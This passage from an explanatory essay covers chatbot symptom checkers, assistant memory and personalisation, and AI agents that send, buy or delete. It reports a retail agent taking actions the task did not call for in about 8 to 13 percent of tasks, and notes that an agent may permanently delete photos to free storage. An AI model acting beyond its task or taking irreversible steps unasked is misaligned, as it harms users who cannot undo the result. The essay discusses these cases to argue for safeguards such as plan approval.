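A form keeps people from forgetting to mention anything its designer thought to ask about. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed-choice symptom questionnaire with a chatbot on the same public website. Both used the same medical reasoning system, and users completed 116,890 sessions across the two.

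People finished 73 percent of the questionnaires they started and 54 percent of the chats, and the chats took about twice as long. The completed chats gathered slightly more information, with a median of 36 symptoms and risk factors compared with 32. They were also far more likely to record a recent stressful event, but the researchers attributed this to an open question that only the chatbot asked, which a form could also include.

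The chatbot's users were spread more evenly across age groups, and a slightly larger share were 45 or over, so there's no sign that older people avoid chat. But visitors chose which tool to use, and the researchers work for or with the company that makes both. The chatbot also had to turn people's own words into standard medical terms. In an early internal check, its precision was 73 percent, so about a quarter of what it extracted was wrong. A questionnaire leaves that translation to the patient, which only works if the patient recognises the terms.

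Memory could spare people from explaining themselves every time. An assistant that remembers "never delete my photos" can apply it to a request that doesn't mention photos. There is more evidence on how memory affects people than on whether it helps a model understand them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version had no information about them, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a questionnaire.

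How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they used. But personalisation affected how they shared information and sought advice. Someone who turns on memory to get better help with a phone may therefore disclose different information, which the company then holds.

An assistant may remember instructions from the user, such as "Ask before deleting", or descriptions of the user, such as "Is 72 and struggles with technology". A description could lead the model to leave things out, as Claude did in the 2024 experiment with invented biographies. Group labels are also poor predictors of behaviour. When Seshadri and colleagues gave their simulated customers a name and a city from a particular country, the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants but rose by 8.6 for Kenyans. A safer design would store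 what people have asked for, let them read and delete it, and leave out guesses about who they are.

### When the agent sends, buys or deletes

The agent in the retail trial changed orders itself, so its mistakes took effect, whereas most of the mistakes in the medical trial only appeared on a screen, where a person could still ignore them. The retail agent's most common error with real customers was taking the right action with the wrong details. This is also one of the hardest errors to spot, because when the agent reports an exchange, it has made one, even though the details are wrong. In about 8 to 13 percent of tasks, depending on the group, it also did something the task didn't call for.

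A chatbot's reply usually gives the user a chance to notice a misreading. The teenager who gets advice about an overheating phone knows straight away that the chatbot misunderstood "cooked". An agent may act on the same misreading before anyone sees it, and some actions can't be undone. A user can correct an email while it is still a draft, but not after the recipient has read it. An iPhone keeps deleted photos for up to 30 days, but they still take up space, so an agent trying to free storage has a reason to delete them permanently.

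If the agent showed its plan before acting, the user would have that chance again. There is little direct evidence on how well this works for different groups, though the map study shows how much people benefit when they can see each change and reverse it. Showing plans also slows down every task, and people who have approved twenty harmless plans may not read the next one. An agent could limit both problems by asking for approval only before steps that are hard to undo.

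The plan also has to use words the user understands. The technician would understand "Optimise media library and purge local cache", but the retired woman might well approve it because it sounds competent. She could see a reason to refuse if the plan were worded "Delete 1,204 photos, including all the ones from before 2019".
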